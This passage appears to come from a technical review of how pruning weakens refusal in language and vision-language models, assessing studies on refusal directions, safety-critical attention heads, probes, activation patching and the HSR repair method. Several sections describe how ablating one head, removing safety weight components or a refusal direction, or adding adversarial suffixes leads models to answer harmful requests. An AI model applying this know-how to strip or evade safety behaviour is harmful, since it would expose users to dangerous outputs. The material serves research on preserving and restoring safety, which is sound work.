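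This result probably makes refusal look more separable from general ability than it is. Wei and colleagues identified refusals by stock phrases, so incoherent text without those phrases counted as a successful attack and raised the ASR. Also, random guessing would score about 0.37 on the six tasks, so a model that falls from 0.58 to 0.50 has lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing.

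A second experiment, by Wei and colleagues, is more convincing. They split each weight matrix into components, each of which affects the layer's output along a single direction. They then removed the main safety components, leaving in place whatever these shared with the main utility components. In one case, accuracy stayed at 0.58 while the ASR rose to 71% on ordinary harmful prompts and above 90% under both attacks, so refusal can evidently fail without general damage. But each component is spread over many individual weights, so the experiment doesn't show that restoring a few of them would be enough to restore refusal.

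Li and colleagues build on this work to explain why pruning harms safety. They argue that if the weights behind refusal contribute little to utility, a method that ranks weights by utility is likely to delete them. This argument has a gap, because Wei and colleagues got their best results by excluding roughly the top 5% of weights by utility from their safety set, whereas pruning at 50% sparsity deletes the bottom half. A weight just outside the top 5% could be in the safety set and still rank well above the pruning cutoff.

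To see where safety and utility weights differ in Qwen2.5-VL, Li and colleagues compared the top 10% for each, layer by layer. They used the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

An index of 1 means the sets are identical, while two random selections of 10% would score about 0.05. In the attention blocks, the overlap between safety and utility weights falls towards the middle layers and rises again in the later ones. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the middle layers contain more weights devoted to recognising harmful requests. The overlap is also smaller in the output matrix, which combines the heads, than in the query, key and value matrices.

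The comparison doesn't measure how many important safety weights fall in the bottom half for utility, the half that pruning at 50% sparsity removes. Li and colleagues also conclude from other experiments that weights important for safety tend to contribute strongly to utility. If so, many of them should survive pruning.

Wei and colleagues made a similar comparison with the top 5% of weights in Llama-2-7B-chat and found that safety and utility weights overlapped less in the feed-forward blocks than in the attention blocks. If pruning mainly deletes weights that are useful for safety and little else, much of the damage should be in the feed-forward blocks. Li and colleagues' repair method, HSR, can't undo that damage because it works only inside attention heads.

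A model can also stop refusing when most of its safety weights are untouched. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmless examples, and its attack success rate (ASR) rose to 94%. When they repeated the fine-tuning with 67% of the weights frozen, chosen by safety score, the ASR still reached 89%.

### Refusal lost through many small errors

Pruning could also weaken refusal without deleting any weight especially important for it. Wanda limits the error in each layer's output, but the next layer receives slightly altered inputs and adds its own error. Wanda uses these altered inputs to score the next layer but does not correct them. Elluru and colleagues point out that keeping the distortion in each layer small does not preserve the computation of the whole model.

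Refusal may be especially vulnerable to pruning because it develops over many layers. Elluru and colleagues converted the internal state of LLaVA-v1.6-13B at each layer into probabilities for the next token. On harmful inputs, the total probability of refusal words such as "Sorry" rose from 0.05% at layer 12 to 1.4% at layer 16 and 19.6% by layer 37. Errors in any of these layers could lower that probability. The first words of a response also strongly influence the rest, so a small shift at the start can turn a refusal into a full answer.

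Suppose "Sorry" is ahead of "Sure" by 1.5 points in the scores that the model converts into probabilities. If pruning reduces this lead by 0.06 in each of 28 layers, the total reduction is 1.68. "Sure" then leads by 0.18 and the model complies, even though the reduction in each layer was small.

Li and colleagues' comparison of pruning methods partly fits this explanation. All three methods used harmless calibration data on Qwen2.5-VL, but the model lost far more safety with Wanda than with SparseGPT, so the choice of data can't be the whole cause. SparseGPT's compensation may have kept the accumulated error smaller, but SparseGPT also selects different weights from Wanda, and Li and colleagues did not test the two effects separately.

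Elluru and colleagues examined more directly how pruning changes a model's internal features, recurring patterns of activity that often correspond to something recognisable in the input. They used a crosscoder, a small network trained on the activations of both the original and compressed models. It learns one list of features for both models and gives each feature a separate vector for each model. The relative lengths of the two vectors indicate whether the feature exists in both models. Their cosine similarity indicates whether the feature has kept its direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

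| Model | Compression | Features found in both models | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-VQA | Wanda, 50% | 98% | 0.10 |
| BLIP-VQA | 4-bit quantization | 64% | 0.69 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Wanda, 50% | 92% | 0.47 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 4-bit quantization | 76% | 0.73 |

Wanda kept nearly all the features but strongly rotated many of them and weakened some. It also harmed ordinary performance more than quantization did. LLaVA's accuracy on GQA, a test of questions about images, fell from 54.1% to 47.5% with Wanda and to 51.8% with quantization. Widespread distortion explains this pattern better than the loss of a few specialised features.

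However, these experiments covered only the vision encoder and the connector, not the language model, and used 672 harmless examples about the colour or size of objects, so they can't show whether pruning rotates the features involved in refusal. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because Elluru and colleagues trained crosscoders with at least 3,072 features on about 470 examples. At one setting, 61% to 75% of the features in the Wanda comparisons never became active.

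In separate tests of LLaVA-v1.6-13B, pruning the components ranked most important for safety did no more harm than pruning random ones. The researchers therefore described refusal as a distributed process that tolerates limited damage but fails when pruning affects the whole model.

### Refusal directions after pruning

The closest evidence for the language model itself comes from Chhabra and Khalili's *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They compressed two text-only models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and examined the direction in each model's activations that controls refusal. Andy Arditi and others had already found such a direction in uncompressed models.

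To find the refusal direction, Chhabra and Khalili averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful prompts and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones. They did this for each layer and several token positions, then chose the vector that most strongly controlled refusal on other prompts. Removing this direction from the activations should make the model answer harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

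A single direction still passed both tests after pruning at 50% sparsity, so the basic mechanism had survived. But the direction itself had changed. Its cosine similarity to the original was between 0.34 and 0.90 in the pruned models, compared with at least 0.99 after 8-bit or 4-bit quantization. The table compares these shifts with the ASR on 100 harmful prompts, with and without an added suffix designed to defeat refusal:

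| Model | Pruning at 50% | Cosine similarity | ASR, ordinary prompts | ASR, with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | None | – | 16% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | Wanda, harmless data | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
| Llama 2 | Wanda, refusal data | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| Llama 2 | Magnitude | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 3 | None | – | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3 | Wanda, harmless data | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |
| Llama 3 | Wanda, refusal data | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |

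Chhabra and Khalili attribute the loss of safety to the change in the direction, but their results only partly support this. In both models, calibrating Wanda on refusals moved the direction further than calibrating on harmless data, yet the ASR with the suffix was lower. In most of the pruned models, the chosen direction came from a different layer or token position than in the original, and such directions can differ even within an unpruned model. In the one pruned model where the layer and token position both stayed the same, the cosine similarity with the original direction was 0.90.

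The results are better evidence that calibration data matter. With the suffix, pruning with harmless calibration data raised Llama 2's ASR by 15 points, and using refusal data instead avoided 11 points of that increase. In Llama 3, it avoided 9 of 12 points. These numbers may overstate the benefit because the calibration and test prompts came from the same benchmark. Chhabra and Khalili also identified refusals by stock phrases. Still, the mismatch between harmless calibration data and harmful prompts plausibly explains much of the safety loss in these models.

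The results on ordinary prompts are harder to reconcile with the idea that pruning deletes the few weights behind refusal. Wanda used harmless data to choose half of Llama 2's weights for removal, and the attack success rate rose by one point. When Wei and colleagues deleted less than 3% of the same model's weights, it answered nearly all of the same 100 test prompts. Wanda must have left enough of this smaller set in place for the model to keep refusing.

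Chhabra and Khalili also tried a repair that restores no deleted weights. It edits the matrices that produce the attention and feed-forward outputs of one layer, using the refusal direction $r$ of the original model:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \alpha r r^{\top} W$$

This strengthens the part of the layer's output along the original direction, and $\alpha$ controls by how much. The ASR fell in most tests, but rose slightly in one test of a magnitude-pruned model. For Llama 2 pruned on harmless data, the ASR under the suffix attack fell by 41%, from 24% to about 14%. Accuracy on ordinary tasks changed by no more than two points. The edit fills in zeros in the chosen layer, which makes the model less sparse.

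A model may also keep an ability to refuse that it no longer uses. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) studied text-only models that had become less safe through training for long reasoning. In two of them, changing only the prompt reduced harmful responses on one benchmark from 29% to 1%. Those models had not been compressed, but something similar may happen after pruning. That would help explain why pruned Qwen2-VL-7B, which received a safety prompt in Li, Wang and Duan's tests, lost so little safety on average.

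### What this means for restoring a few weights

If pruning weakens refusal mainly by deleting a few specialised weights, putting those weights back should recover most of the lost refusals and barely change utility. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen weights should have almost no effect. Choosing the right weights should matter much more than restoring a large number.

If the safety loss comes from many small errors, restoring a few weights can remove only a small part of the total error. Refusals should return gradually as more weights are restored, and utility should improve too. Choosing weights by their safety scores should then work little better than choosing any weights that reduce the layers' errors by the same amount.

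A partial recovery would be compatible with both explanations. In the example with 28 layers, "Sure" ended up 0.18 ahead of "Sorry". Undoing the damage in just four layers would put "Sorry" ahead by 0.06, and the model would refuse again. A small repair can therefore recover refusals on borderline prompts even when the damage is spread throughout the model, but it would fail on prompts where pruning has moved the model further towards compliance. If a small repair recovered refusals on those prompts too, and restoring the same number of random weights did not, that would be much stronger evidence that refusal depends on a few specialised weights.

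## How attention heads are scored for their contribution to safety

HSR restores pruned weights only inside a few attention heads, so the repair depends on picking the right ones. Li and colleagues rank heads by the Safety Head Importance Score (Ships), which measures how much disabling a head changes the model's handling of harmful prompts. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Ships for text-only models. Other researchers look for heads whose output reveals that a prompt is harmful, or copy activations from harmless prompts into harmful ones to see which parts of a model control refusal.

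### Disabling one head

Zhou and colleagues disable a head by multiplying one of its matrices by a tiny factor $\epsilon$, such as 0.00001. The effect depends on which matrix they scale.

Scaling the query or key matrix brings all the comparisons between positions close to zero. For $N$ comparisons $z_1, \dots, z_N$, the softmax function then gives

$$\text{softmax}(\epsilon z)_k \approx \frac{1+\epsilon z_k}{N+\epsilon\sum_j z_j} \approx \frac{1}{N}$$

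The head now gives equal weight to every position it can attend to. At the last token of a 20-token request, it outputs a plain average of 20 value vectors, to which the words "bomb" and "the" each contribute 5%. Zhou and colleagues call this undifferentiated attention. The head still contributes to the layer's output, but it can no longer give some words more weight than others.

Scaling the value matrix leaves the attention pattern unchanged and multiplies the head's output by $\epsilon$, so the head adds almost nothing to the layer's output.

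### The score for a single prompt

The model processes a harmful prompt twice, once intact and once with head $h$ disabled. Each run gives a probability for every token that could come next. Ships is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original probabilities $p$ and the new ones $p_{-h}$:

$$\text{Ships}(q,h) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{p_{-h}(t)}$$

Here $q$ is the prompt and the sum covers all possible tokens $t$. The result is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

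Suppose, for simplicity, that the model can only start its answer by refusing or by complying. If disabling a head lowers the probability of refusal from 0.9 to 0.6, the score is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.23 \text{ nats}$$

A drop from 0.9 to 0.88 scores only about 0.002. A drop 15 times as large scores more than 100 times as high, so the score sharply separates a few influential heads from the rest.

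KL divergence measures how much the model's output probabilities change, but not whether refusal becomes more or less likely, so a high score does not necessarily mean that refusal fell. A rise in refusal from 0.9 to 0.996 also scores about 0.23. A change in wording alone can score about the same. Suppose the model starts 90% of its answers with "Sorry" and 10% with "I cannot", and disabling a head changes these shares to 60% and 40%. The score is again about 0.23, even though the model still refuses every time.

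Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals to different harmful prompts are very similar and that disabling most heads has little effect, so any departure from the usual refusal probably moves the model towards compliance. This is a reasonable guess for a model that refuses nearly everything, but some heads suppress refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies such heads in reasoning models and tries to make the models safer by disabling them. A head of this kind could get a high Ships score, and restoring its pruned weights might then make a model less safe.

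A signed score would avoid this problem. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes Ships as the average drop in the probability of refusal, with any rise counted as zero. The drop from 0.9 to 0.6 would score 0.3, and the rise to 0.996 would score 0. This formula suits the purpose better, but it differs from the one Zhou and colleagues defined and Li and colleagues adopted.

### The score for a whole set of prompts

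A head can score highly on one prompt and hardly matter on others. To find heads that matter across a set of harmful prompts, Zhou and colleagues compare the model's internal representations instead of its output probabilities.

They take the activation from the top layer for each prompt and stack these activations as the rows of a matrix $M$. Singular value decomposition then splits the matrix into three parts:

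$$M = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $U$ describe the main patterns across the prompts, with the strongest first. One column might have high values for prompts about weapons and low values for prompts about fraud. Zhou and colleagues repeat the calculation with a head disabled, keep the first $r$ columns from each run, and measure the principal angles between the two sets of columns. These are the angles between the directions that match most closely in the two sets. The score is their sum:

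$$\text{Ships}(D,h) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \cos^{-1}\left(\sigma_k\right)$$

$D$ is the set of prompts, and $\sigma_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of $U_\theta^{\top}U_A$, where $U_\theta$ comes from the intact model and $U_A$ from the same model with the head disabled. If $r = 2$ and the singular values are 0.99 and 0.70, the angles are about 8° and 46°, and the head's score is their sum, 54°, or 0.94 radians.

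This version has no direction either, and it measures refusal less directly because it doesn't use the model's answer. It can also miss large changes. If disabling a head rotated all the prompts' activations in the same way, $U$ would not change and the head would score zero, even though the rotation could in principle turn every refusal into an answer.

Because heads may work together, Zhou and colleagues also search for groups of heads. Their algorithm, Sahara, starts with the top-scoring head, tries disabling each of the others along with it, and keeps the one that raises the score most. It repeats this until the group reaches the chosen size, usually no more than five. The search took 6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 850 hours for methods that generate a full answer after disabling each head. Li and colleagues skip this search and take the heads with the highest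 individual scores.

### Disabling the top-scoring heads

In text-only models, flattening the attention of a single head can greatly weaken safety. Zhou and colleagues chose the top-scoring head separately for each prompt and disabled it. This raised the average attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-2-7B-chat on three sets of harmful prompts from 4% to 64%, although the change involved only about 0.006% of the model's weights. For Vicuna-7B-v1.5, the ASR rose from 27% to 55%.

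They then used the dataset-level score to choose the same heads for all prompts. The table gives the resulting change in ASR on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, in percentage points:

| Model | How they disabled the heads | 1 head | 3 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Undifferentiated attention | +58 | +68 | +63 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Silencing | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | Undifferentiated attention | +24 | +41 | +36 |
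| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | Silencing | +16 | +4 | +5 |

Zhou and colleagues also flattened the attention of each of Llama 2's 1,024 heads in turn. Head 26 in layer 2 accounted for most of the effect on safety, and most of the other heads had a negligible effect. The attack success rate (ASR) stopped rising after about three heads were flattened because the model began to produce nonsense, which they counted as a failed attack.

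Flattening and silencing shared almost none of their top ten heads for Llama 2, and silencing the top heads barely changed the model's ASR. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the important heads extract information about harm from the prompt, which averaging over all positions would blur. But a flattened head also keeps sending an unusual signal to later layers, and that signal may cause some of the damage, rather than the loss of the head's normal output. Zhou and colleagues also note that other parts of the model may take over from a disabled head, so a low score doesn't prove that a head is unimportant.

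Safety training may have changed these heads very little. When Zhou and colleagues replaced an aligned model's attention weights with those from before safety training, the model stayed nearly as safe. Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, which were trained from the same base model, also shared many of their top-scoring heads. The heads may therefore supply general information about a request that later parts of the model use to refuse. If safety training mostly changed the feed-forward blocks, restoring attention heads alone would leave some of the pruning damage unrepaired.

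The exact ASRs are uncertain because Zhou and colleagues identified refusals by keywords. Their list includes common words such as "However" and "illegal", so some harmful answers probably counted as refusals. They did not count very short or repetitive responses as successful attacks, but other nonsense could still have counted. Neither error seems likely to explain a rise of around 60 points from a single head, especially since the model's scores on ordinary tasks fell only a little.

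### Adapting Ships to vision-language models

Scaling a query matrix and scaling a key matrix have the same effect in Llama-2-7B-chat, where each head has its own copy of both. That is not so in models with grouped-query attention, so Li and colleagues rewrote the two ways of disabling a head:

$$h_i^{\text{flat}} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\epsilon\, Q_i K_{\lfloor i/g \rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{\lfloor i/g \rfloor}, \qquad h_i^{\text{silent}} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/g \rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\epsilon\, V_{\lfloor i/g \rfloor}$$

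Query head $i$ uses key/value head $\lfloor i/g \rfloor$, which is $i/g$ rounded down, where $g$ is the group size and head numbering starts at zero. In Qwen2.5-VL, $g$ is seven, so query heads 14 to 20 all use key/value head 2. Scaling the query matrix of head 15 affects only that head. Scaling the shared value matrix would disable all seven, unless the scaling applies only where head 15 uses the values.

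Li and colleagues calculate Ships on the original model, before pruning. The score therefore reflects how much the intact model relies on a head, regardless of whether pruning damages it. The top-ranked head could have lost only weights that hardly matter, while a lower-ranked head was badly damaged.

Li and colleagues' ranking also doesn't account for heads that the model needs for every kind of prompt. Disabling a head that helps the model read any image will change its response to harmful prompts too. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) deals with this by scoring the heads of LVLMs on both harmful prompts and 100 harmless questions about images, then excluding heads that rank near the top on both. The remaining heads were concentrated in the earlier layers. On prompts that the models had previously refused, disabling the top five heads raised the ASR by 59% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 67%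 in MiniGPT-v2-7B. This is good evidence that a few heads can control refusal in LVLMs as well, at least in models whose safety is fairly weak to begin with.

### Heads that reveal harmful prompts

Another way to find safety-related heads is to test whether their output shows that a prompt is harmful. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, did this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. For each head, they took the output $a$ at the last position of the prompt, just before the model generates its first token, and trained a probe to estimate the probability that the prompt is harmful:

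$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta \cdot a}}$$

The vector $\theta$ contains the probe's learned weights. The harmful prompts came from MM-SafetyBench, and the harmless ones from a matching set that other researchers had generated in a similar way.

With 10% of the data for training, the probes reached more than 80% accuracy on over half of the heads, all of which would have qualified as "safety heads". Zheng and colleagues therefore reduced the training data to 0.1%, or two examples, and repeated the experiment 20 times. The probes then reached high accuracy on only a small group of heads. A probe trained on one harmful and one harmless example can learn little more than the difference between those two activations. It will work on other prompts only if harmful and harmless prompts differ in much the same way throughout the dataset, so high accuracy after so little training indicates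 a strong and consistent signal.

That signal may not represent harm. In MM-SafetyBench, only the images distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, so a probe might have learned what kinds of picture appear in each set. A classifier using the vision encoder alone reached 92.6% to 94.0% accuracy, close to the 95.4% that Zheng and colleagues achieved with the language model's safety heads. The results on VLGuard are more convincing because the harm there can be in the image or the text. On that dataset, accuracy was 50% with the vision encoder, no better than chance, and 98.4% with the safety heads. A detector trained on MM-SafetyBench also classified 88.6% of VLGuard prompts correctly.

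A probe can accurately identify harmful prompts from a head's output even when the model doesn't use that information to refuse them. LLaVA-1.5-7B failed to refuse 87% of the harmful prompts in MM-SafetyBench, although its heads contained enough information to identify nearly all of them. Zheng and colleagues fed the output of the safety heads to a separate detector, which added an instruction to refuse whenever it found a harmful prompt. This reduced the ASR to 3.6%, but it also reduced the share of harmless requests that the model answered from 94.9% to 90.0%.

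To test whether the heads affect refusal directly, Zheng and colleagues disabled 32 of them by scaling their attention matrices. Their description of the results is inconsistent. They state that disabling the heads found with 0.1% of the data lowered the share of refusals by 15% and barely affected utility, but then write that refusals steadily increase as they disable more heads. The second statement is probably a mistake, since they conclude that the heads protect the model. Their results on ImgJP, a set of images altered to make a model comply with harmful requests, also support the first. In the table, MM-Vet is a test of ordinary vision and language skills:

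| Safety heads disabled | None | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR on ImgJP | 65.1% | 70.8% | 69.9% | 93.4% |
| MM-Vet score | 30.8 | 32.0 | 33.7 | 29.3 |

Disabling 32 heads raised the attack success rate by only 4.8 points. The large increase came at 64 heads, and in the main experiment Zheng and colleagues found that disabling that many severely damaged the model's general ability. They identified refusals by keywords, so some of the answers counted as successful attacks at 64 heads could be irrelevant or incoherent. The ImgJP test also has no comparison with randomly chosen heads. The test therefore supports only a modest causal role for the heads that the probes selected.

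Zheng and colleagues also counted the heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B that passed their few-shot test. Fewer passed when the prompt included an image than when it was text alone, and more passed after fine-tuning on VLGuard, which raised the refusal rate from 41.9% to 81.3%. They suggest that losing safety heads makes LVLMs vulnerable, but fine-tuning could have made the signal easier to read and increased refusals through separate mechanisms.

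### Activation patching

Activation patching is a more direct test of whether a component causes a behaviour. Researchers run a model on two matched inputs, save its activations on the first, and copy one component's saved activation into the run on the second. If the model's behaviour moves towards its behaviour on the first input, the component causes some of the difference in behaviour between the two inputs.

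Elluru and colleagues applied this to LLaVA-v1.6-13B with harmful and matched harmless inputs from their VLMSafe-420 benchmark. They copied activations from the harmless run into the harmful run and measured how much higher the model scored refusal words such as "Sorry" than compliant words such as "Sure" for the next token. For example, "Sorry" might lead by 2 points on the harmful input and trail by 2 on the harmless one. If patching one component reduces the lead to zero, that component scores 0.5 because it has closed half of the 4-point gap.

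The connector scored highest (0.461), followed by the attention blocks in layers 13 (0.442) and 14 (0.439), the feed-forward block in layer 17 (0.366), the attention block in layer 16 (0.325), the feed-forward block in layer 19 (0.253) and the attention block in layer 15 (0.252). Elluru and colleagues describe these scores as the recovery of refusal, but activations from a harmless input should make the model less likely to refuse. It is safer to read the scores as a measure of how strongly each component influences the choice between refusing and complying.

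The connector may rank first for reasons that have little to do with refusal. In 226 of the 420 pairs, only the text differs, so the connector's output is the same for both inputs and patching it changes nothing. In the other 194, the harm is in the image. If the text is the same in those pairs, replacing the connector's output gives the language model the harmless input, and the score must be 1. The average would then be 194/420, or 0.462, almost exactly what Elluru and colleagues report. The connector would get this score in any model that responds differently to the two inputs.

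The scores for the middle layers can't be explained so simply, and they fit the finding that the probability of refusal words starts to rise between layers 12 and 16. To see whether pruning these components does special harm, Elluru and colleagues applied Wanda at 50% sparsity to selected parts of the model and left the rest intact:

| Pruned components | Genuine refusal | Incoherent output | Compliance |
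|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| Connector only | 35.8% | 1.0% | 63.2% |
| 30 with the highest patching scores | 32.5% | 2.1% | 65.4% |
| 30 chosen at random, average of ten trials | 32.6% | 2.2% | 65.2% |
| The other 51 | 27.7% | 12.6% | 59.7% |

Pruning the top 30 components reduced genuine refusals by almost exactly as much as pruning 30 random ones. Pruning the other 51 caused a larger total loss, but the loss per component was about 0.22 points, as it was for the top 30. This suggests that the number of components pruned mattered more than their patching scores.

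The random groups also contained some high-scoring components. If Elluru and colleagues drew them from all 81 components, each group would have included about 11 of the top 30 on average. This overlap makes a difference between the groups harder to detect, but the top 30 should still have done noticeably worse if the ranking had identified the parts most vulnerable to pruning.

This evidence counts against a repair that targets a few large components, but less strongly against HSR. Each component other than the connector was a whole attention or feed-forward block, and an attention block contains dozens of heads, one of which might be crucial while the rest hardly matter. Wanda also keeps the highest-scoring half of the weights feeding each output, so an important block can still work after pruning even if disabling it would stop the model from refusing.

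### What the different scores show

| Method | What it measures | Parts scored | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | Change in the output or representations after disabling the part | Heads | Whether refusal fell |
| Few-shot probes | How well the part's output separates harmful from harmless prompts | Heads | Whether the model uses the information |
| Activation patching | Shift between refusal and compliance after replacing the part's activation | Blocks and the connector | Whether pruning damages the part |

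Given these differences, it is unsurprising that the methods identify different parts of the model. Head 26 in layer 2 of Llama 2 and the early heads in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* may detect something in the prompt that later layers depend on. The middle blocks that scored highly in activation patching may turn this information into a decision to refuse. This is only one plausible way to reconcile their results, since the studies used different models and scored parts of different sizes.

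Some researchers link heads to refusal more directly, using the refusal direction in a model's activations. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) uses this direction to rank heads in text-only models, then disables the top ones and checks the answers with a version of Llama Guard. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals for safety reasons with refusals based on what a model knows, and finds that a relatively small group of heads accounts for most of the signal along the direction for each kind. This supports concentrating on a few heads, but such a score could miss an early head that affects refusal only by passing information to later ones.

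Every method that disables heads can give misleading scores because language models can partly compensate for a missing component, as *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* points out. Because of this self-repair, two heads that do the same job may each look unimportant when researchers disable them separately. Pruning damages all the heads at once and may remove the backup too. To get the most useful score for a repair, researchers could copy each head's output from the original model into the pruned one on harmful prompts and see whether the pruned model refuses again.

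### Total Ships and safety loss across models

Li and colleagues added up the Ships scores of each of their six LVLMs and compared the totals with the rise in ASR after Wanda pruning at 50% sparsity. The last two columns give possible alternative explanations:

| Model | Rise in ASR (points) | Total Ships | Query heads per key/value head | ASR before pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 15.47 | 18,772 | 7 | 6.77% |
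| Qwen2.5-VL | 12.59 | 22,802 | 7 | 1.88% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 6.29 | 6,956 | 4 | 2.69% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 4.86 | 7,624 | 4 | 12.85% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 2.91 | 3,410 | 4 | 14.69% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 2.82 | 2,048 | 1 | 15.30% |

They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they have no consistent relationship. With $d_i$ as the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ as the number of models,

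$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.886$$

The rankings differ only in the order of the two Qwen models and in the order of Llama-3.2-Vision and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3. A correlation at least this high occurs in 12 of the 720 possible orderings, so unrelated rankings would produce one 1.7% of the time. That calculation treats the six models as independent, although two are Qwen models, three belong to the LLaVA-NeXT family, and two use Llama 3.

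The number of query heads per key/value head predicts the safety loss at least as well. Its rank correlation with the rise in ASR is 0.93, after allowing for ties. A plausible reason is that damage to one shared key or value matrix in a Qwen model affects seven heads at once. Sharing could raise the Ships scores in the same way if disabling one head also scaled a matrix that other heads use. The ASR before pruning predicts the loss nearly as well. The correlation between a lower starting ASR and a larger rise is 0.83. A model that refuses most harmful prompts has more refusals to lose, and disabling its heads may also change its response to those prompts more.

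The number of heads does not explain the pattern, because dividing each model's total by its head count leaves the ranking unchanged. But six models are too few to reliably separate the effects of Ships, shared matrices and initial safety. Even a perfect correlation across models would not show that a model's highest-scoring heads are the ones whose pruned weights need to be restored.

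## How pruned weights are selected and restored inside the chosen heads

A single attention head has hundreds of thousands of weights, and pruning at 50% sparsity deletes about half of them. HSR restores only a small selection of the deleted weights. It scores each weight once on refusals and once on harmless answers, then restores deleted weights that score highly on refusals and not too low on harmless answers.

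### The steps of the algorithm

HSR needs the original model, its pruned copy and two sets of examples from VLGuard, one harmless and one with harmful content and refusals. It then works as follows:

1. Disable each attention head of the original model in turn and select the $h$ heads with the highest Ships scores.
2. Calculate a utility score for every weight in these heads, usually from 128 harmless examples.
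3. Calculate a safety score for the same weights with the same formula, usually from 128 examples of refusals.
4. Find the deleted weights that meet a limit on each score.
5. Copy the original values of those weights into the pruned model.

The weights can be scored with the formula from Wanda, SparseGPT or SNIP. None of the steps involves training, but someone who has only the pruned model can't carry them out.

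When Li and colleagues use the Wanda or SparseGPT formula, they again count only activations from the response, so the safety score measures how much a weight contributes while the model is writing a refusal.

This may undervalue some weights in the key and value matrices. When the model starts to refuse, its heads use keys and values that these matrices calculated from the request, but the scores leave out that calculation. The SNIP version should have less of this problem, because its gradient also reflects how the model processed the request.

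### The rule for choosing weights

Let $S^u(p)$ be the top $p$% of weights by utility score and $S^s(q)$ the top $q$% by safety score. Pruning keeps $S^u(p)$, where $p$ is 50 at 50% sparsity. HSR adds a looser utility limit, $p_{\max}$, and restores this set:

$$S(p,q,p_{\max}) = \left(S^s(q) \cap S^u(p_{\max})\right) - S^u(p)$$

A restored weight must be in the top $q$% for safety and the top $p_{\max}$% for utility, and pruning must have deleted it.

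Suppose a head has ten weights, labelled A to J from the most to the least useful on harmless examples. Pruning keeps A to E. The utility limit is 70%, so A to G qualify. The four weights with the highest safety scores are B, F, G and J.

| Weight | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives pruning | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
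| In the top 70% for utility | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| In the top 40% for safety | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Returns | – | – | – | – | – | yes | yes | no | no | no |

B was not pruned, so it needs no repair. F and G meet both limits, so they get their original values back. J is important for refusal but falls outside the utility limit, so it stays at zero.

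The head in this example gets back two of its five deleted weights, but real repairs restore a far smaller share. In Qwen2.5-VL pruned with Wanda, HSR restored about two of every million deleted weights, or roughly 6,000 if pruning deleted around 3 billion.

With $q$ at 35%, a weight qualifies only if it ranks in the bottom half for utility and the top 35% for safety. Under Wanda, a weight can rise that far only if its input is considerably stronger, relative to the other inputs, during refusals. With $q$ at 50%, a weight also qualifies if it moves from just below the middle of the ranking to just above it. A move that small could depend on which 128 examples the researchers drew.

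### Why there is a utility limit

Li and colleagues set the utility limit so that the restored weights have some value for ordinary tasks and the repair doesn't lower utility too much. Restoring an original weight can lower utility because the errors from deleting several weights sometimes cancel out.

Suppose two inputs always have the same value and their weights are 0.5 and −0.5. Their contributions cancel, so pruning both weights leaves the output unchanged. Restoring only the first weight adds half the input's value to the output, an error that neither the original nor the pruned model had.

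However, the weights that the limit excludes are the least likely to cause this kind of damage, because their low utility scores mean they have little effect on harmless examples. Restoring J should therefore disturb ordinary answers less than restoring F.

The limit also fits poorly with the purpose of the repair, which is to restore weights that matter for refusal but contribute little to utility. J is such a weight, but the limit excludes it. A better argument for the limit is that restoring fewer weights preserves more sparsity.

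### Restoring whole heads instead

To find out whether it helps to choose individual weights, Li and colleagues also tried restoring every deleted weight in the selected heads. They measured ASR on the SafeBench subset and utility on MMBench, with both models pruned by Wanda at 50% sparsity:

| Model | Repair | Weights restored per 10,000 deleted | ASR | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | None | – | 11.2% | 85.15 |
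| Qwen2.5-VL | HSR | 0.020 | 9.0% | 85.01 |
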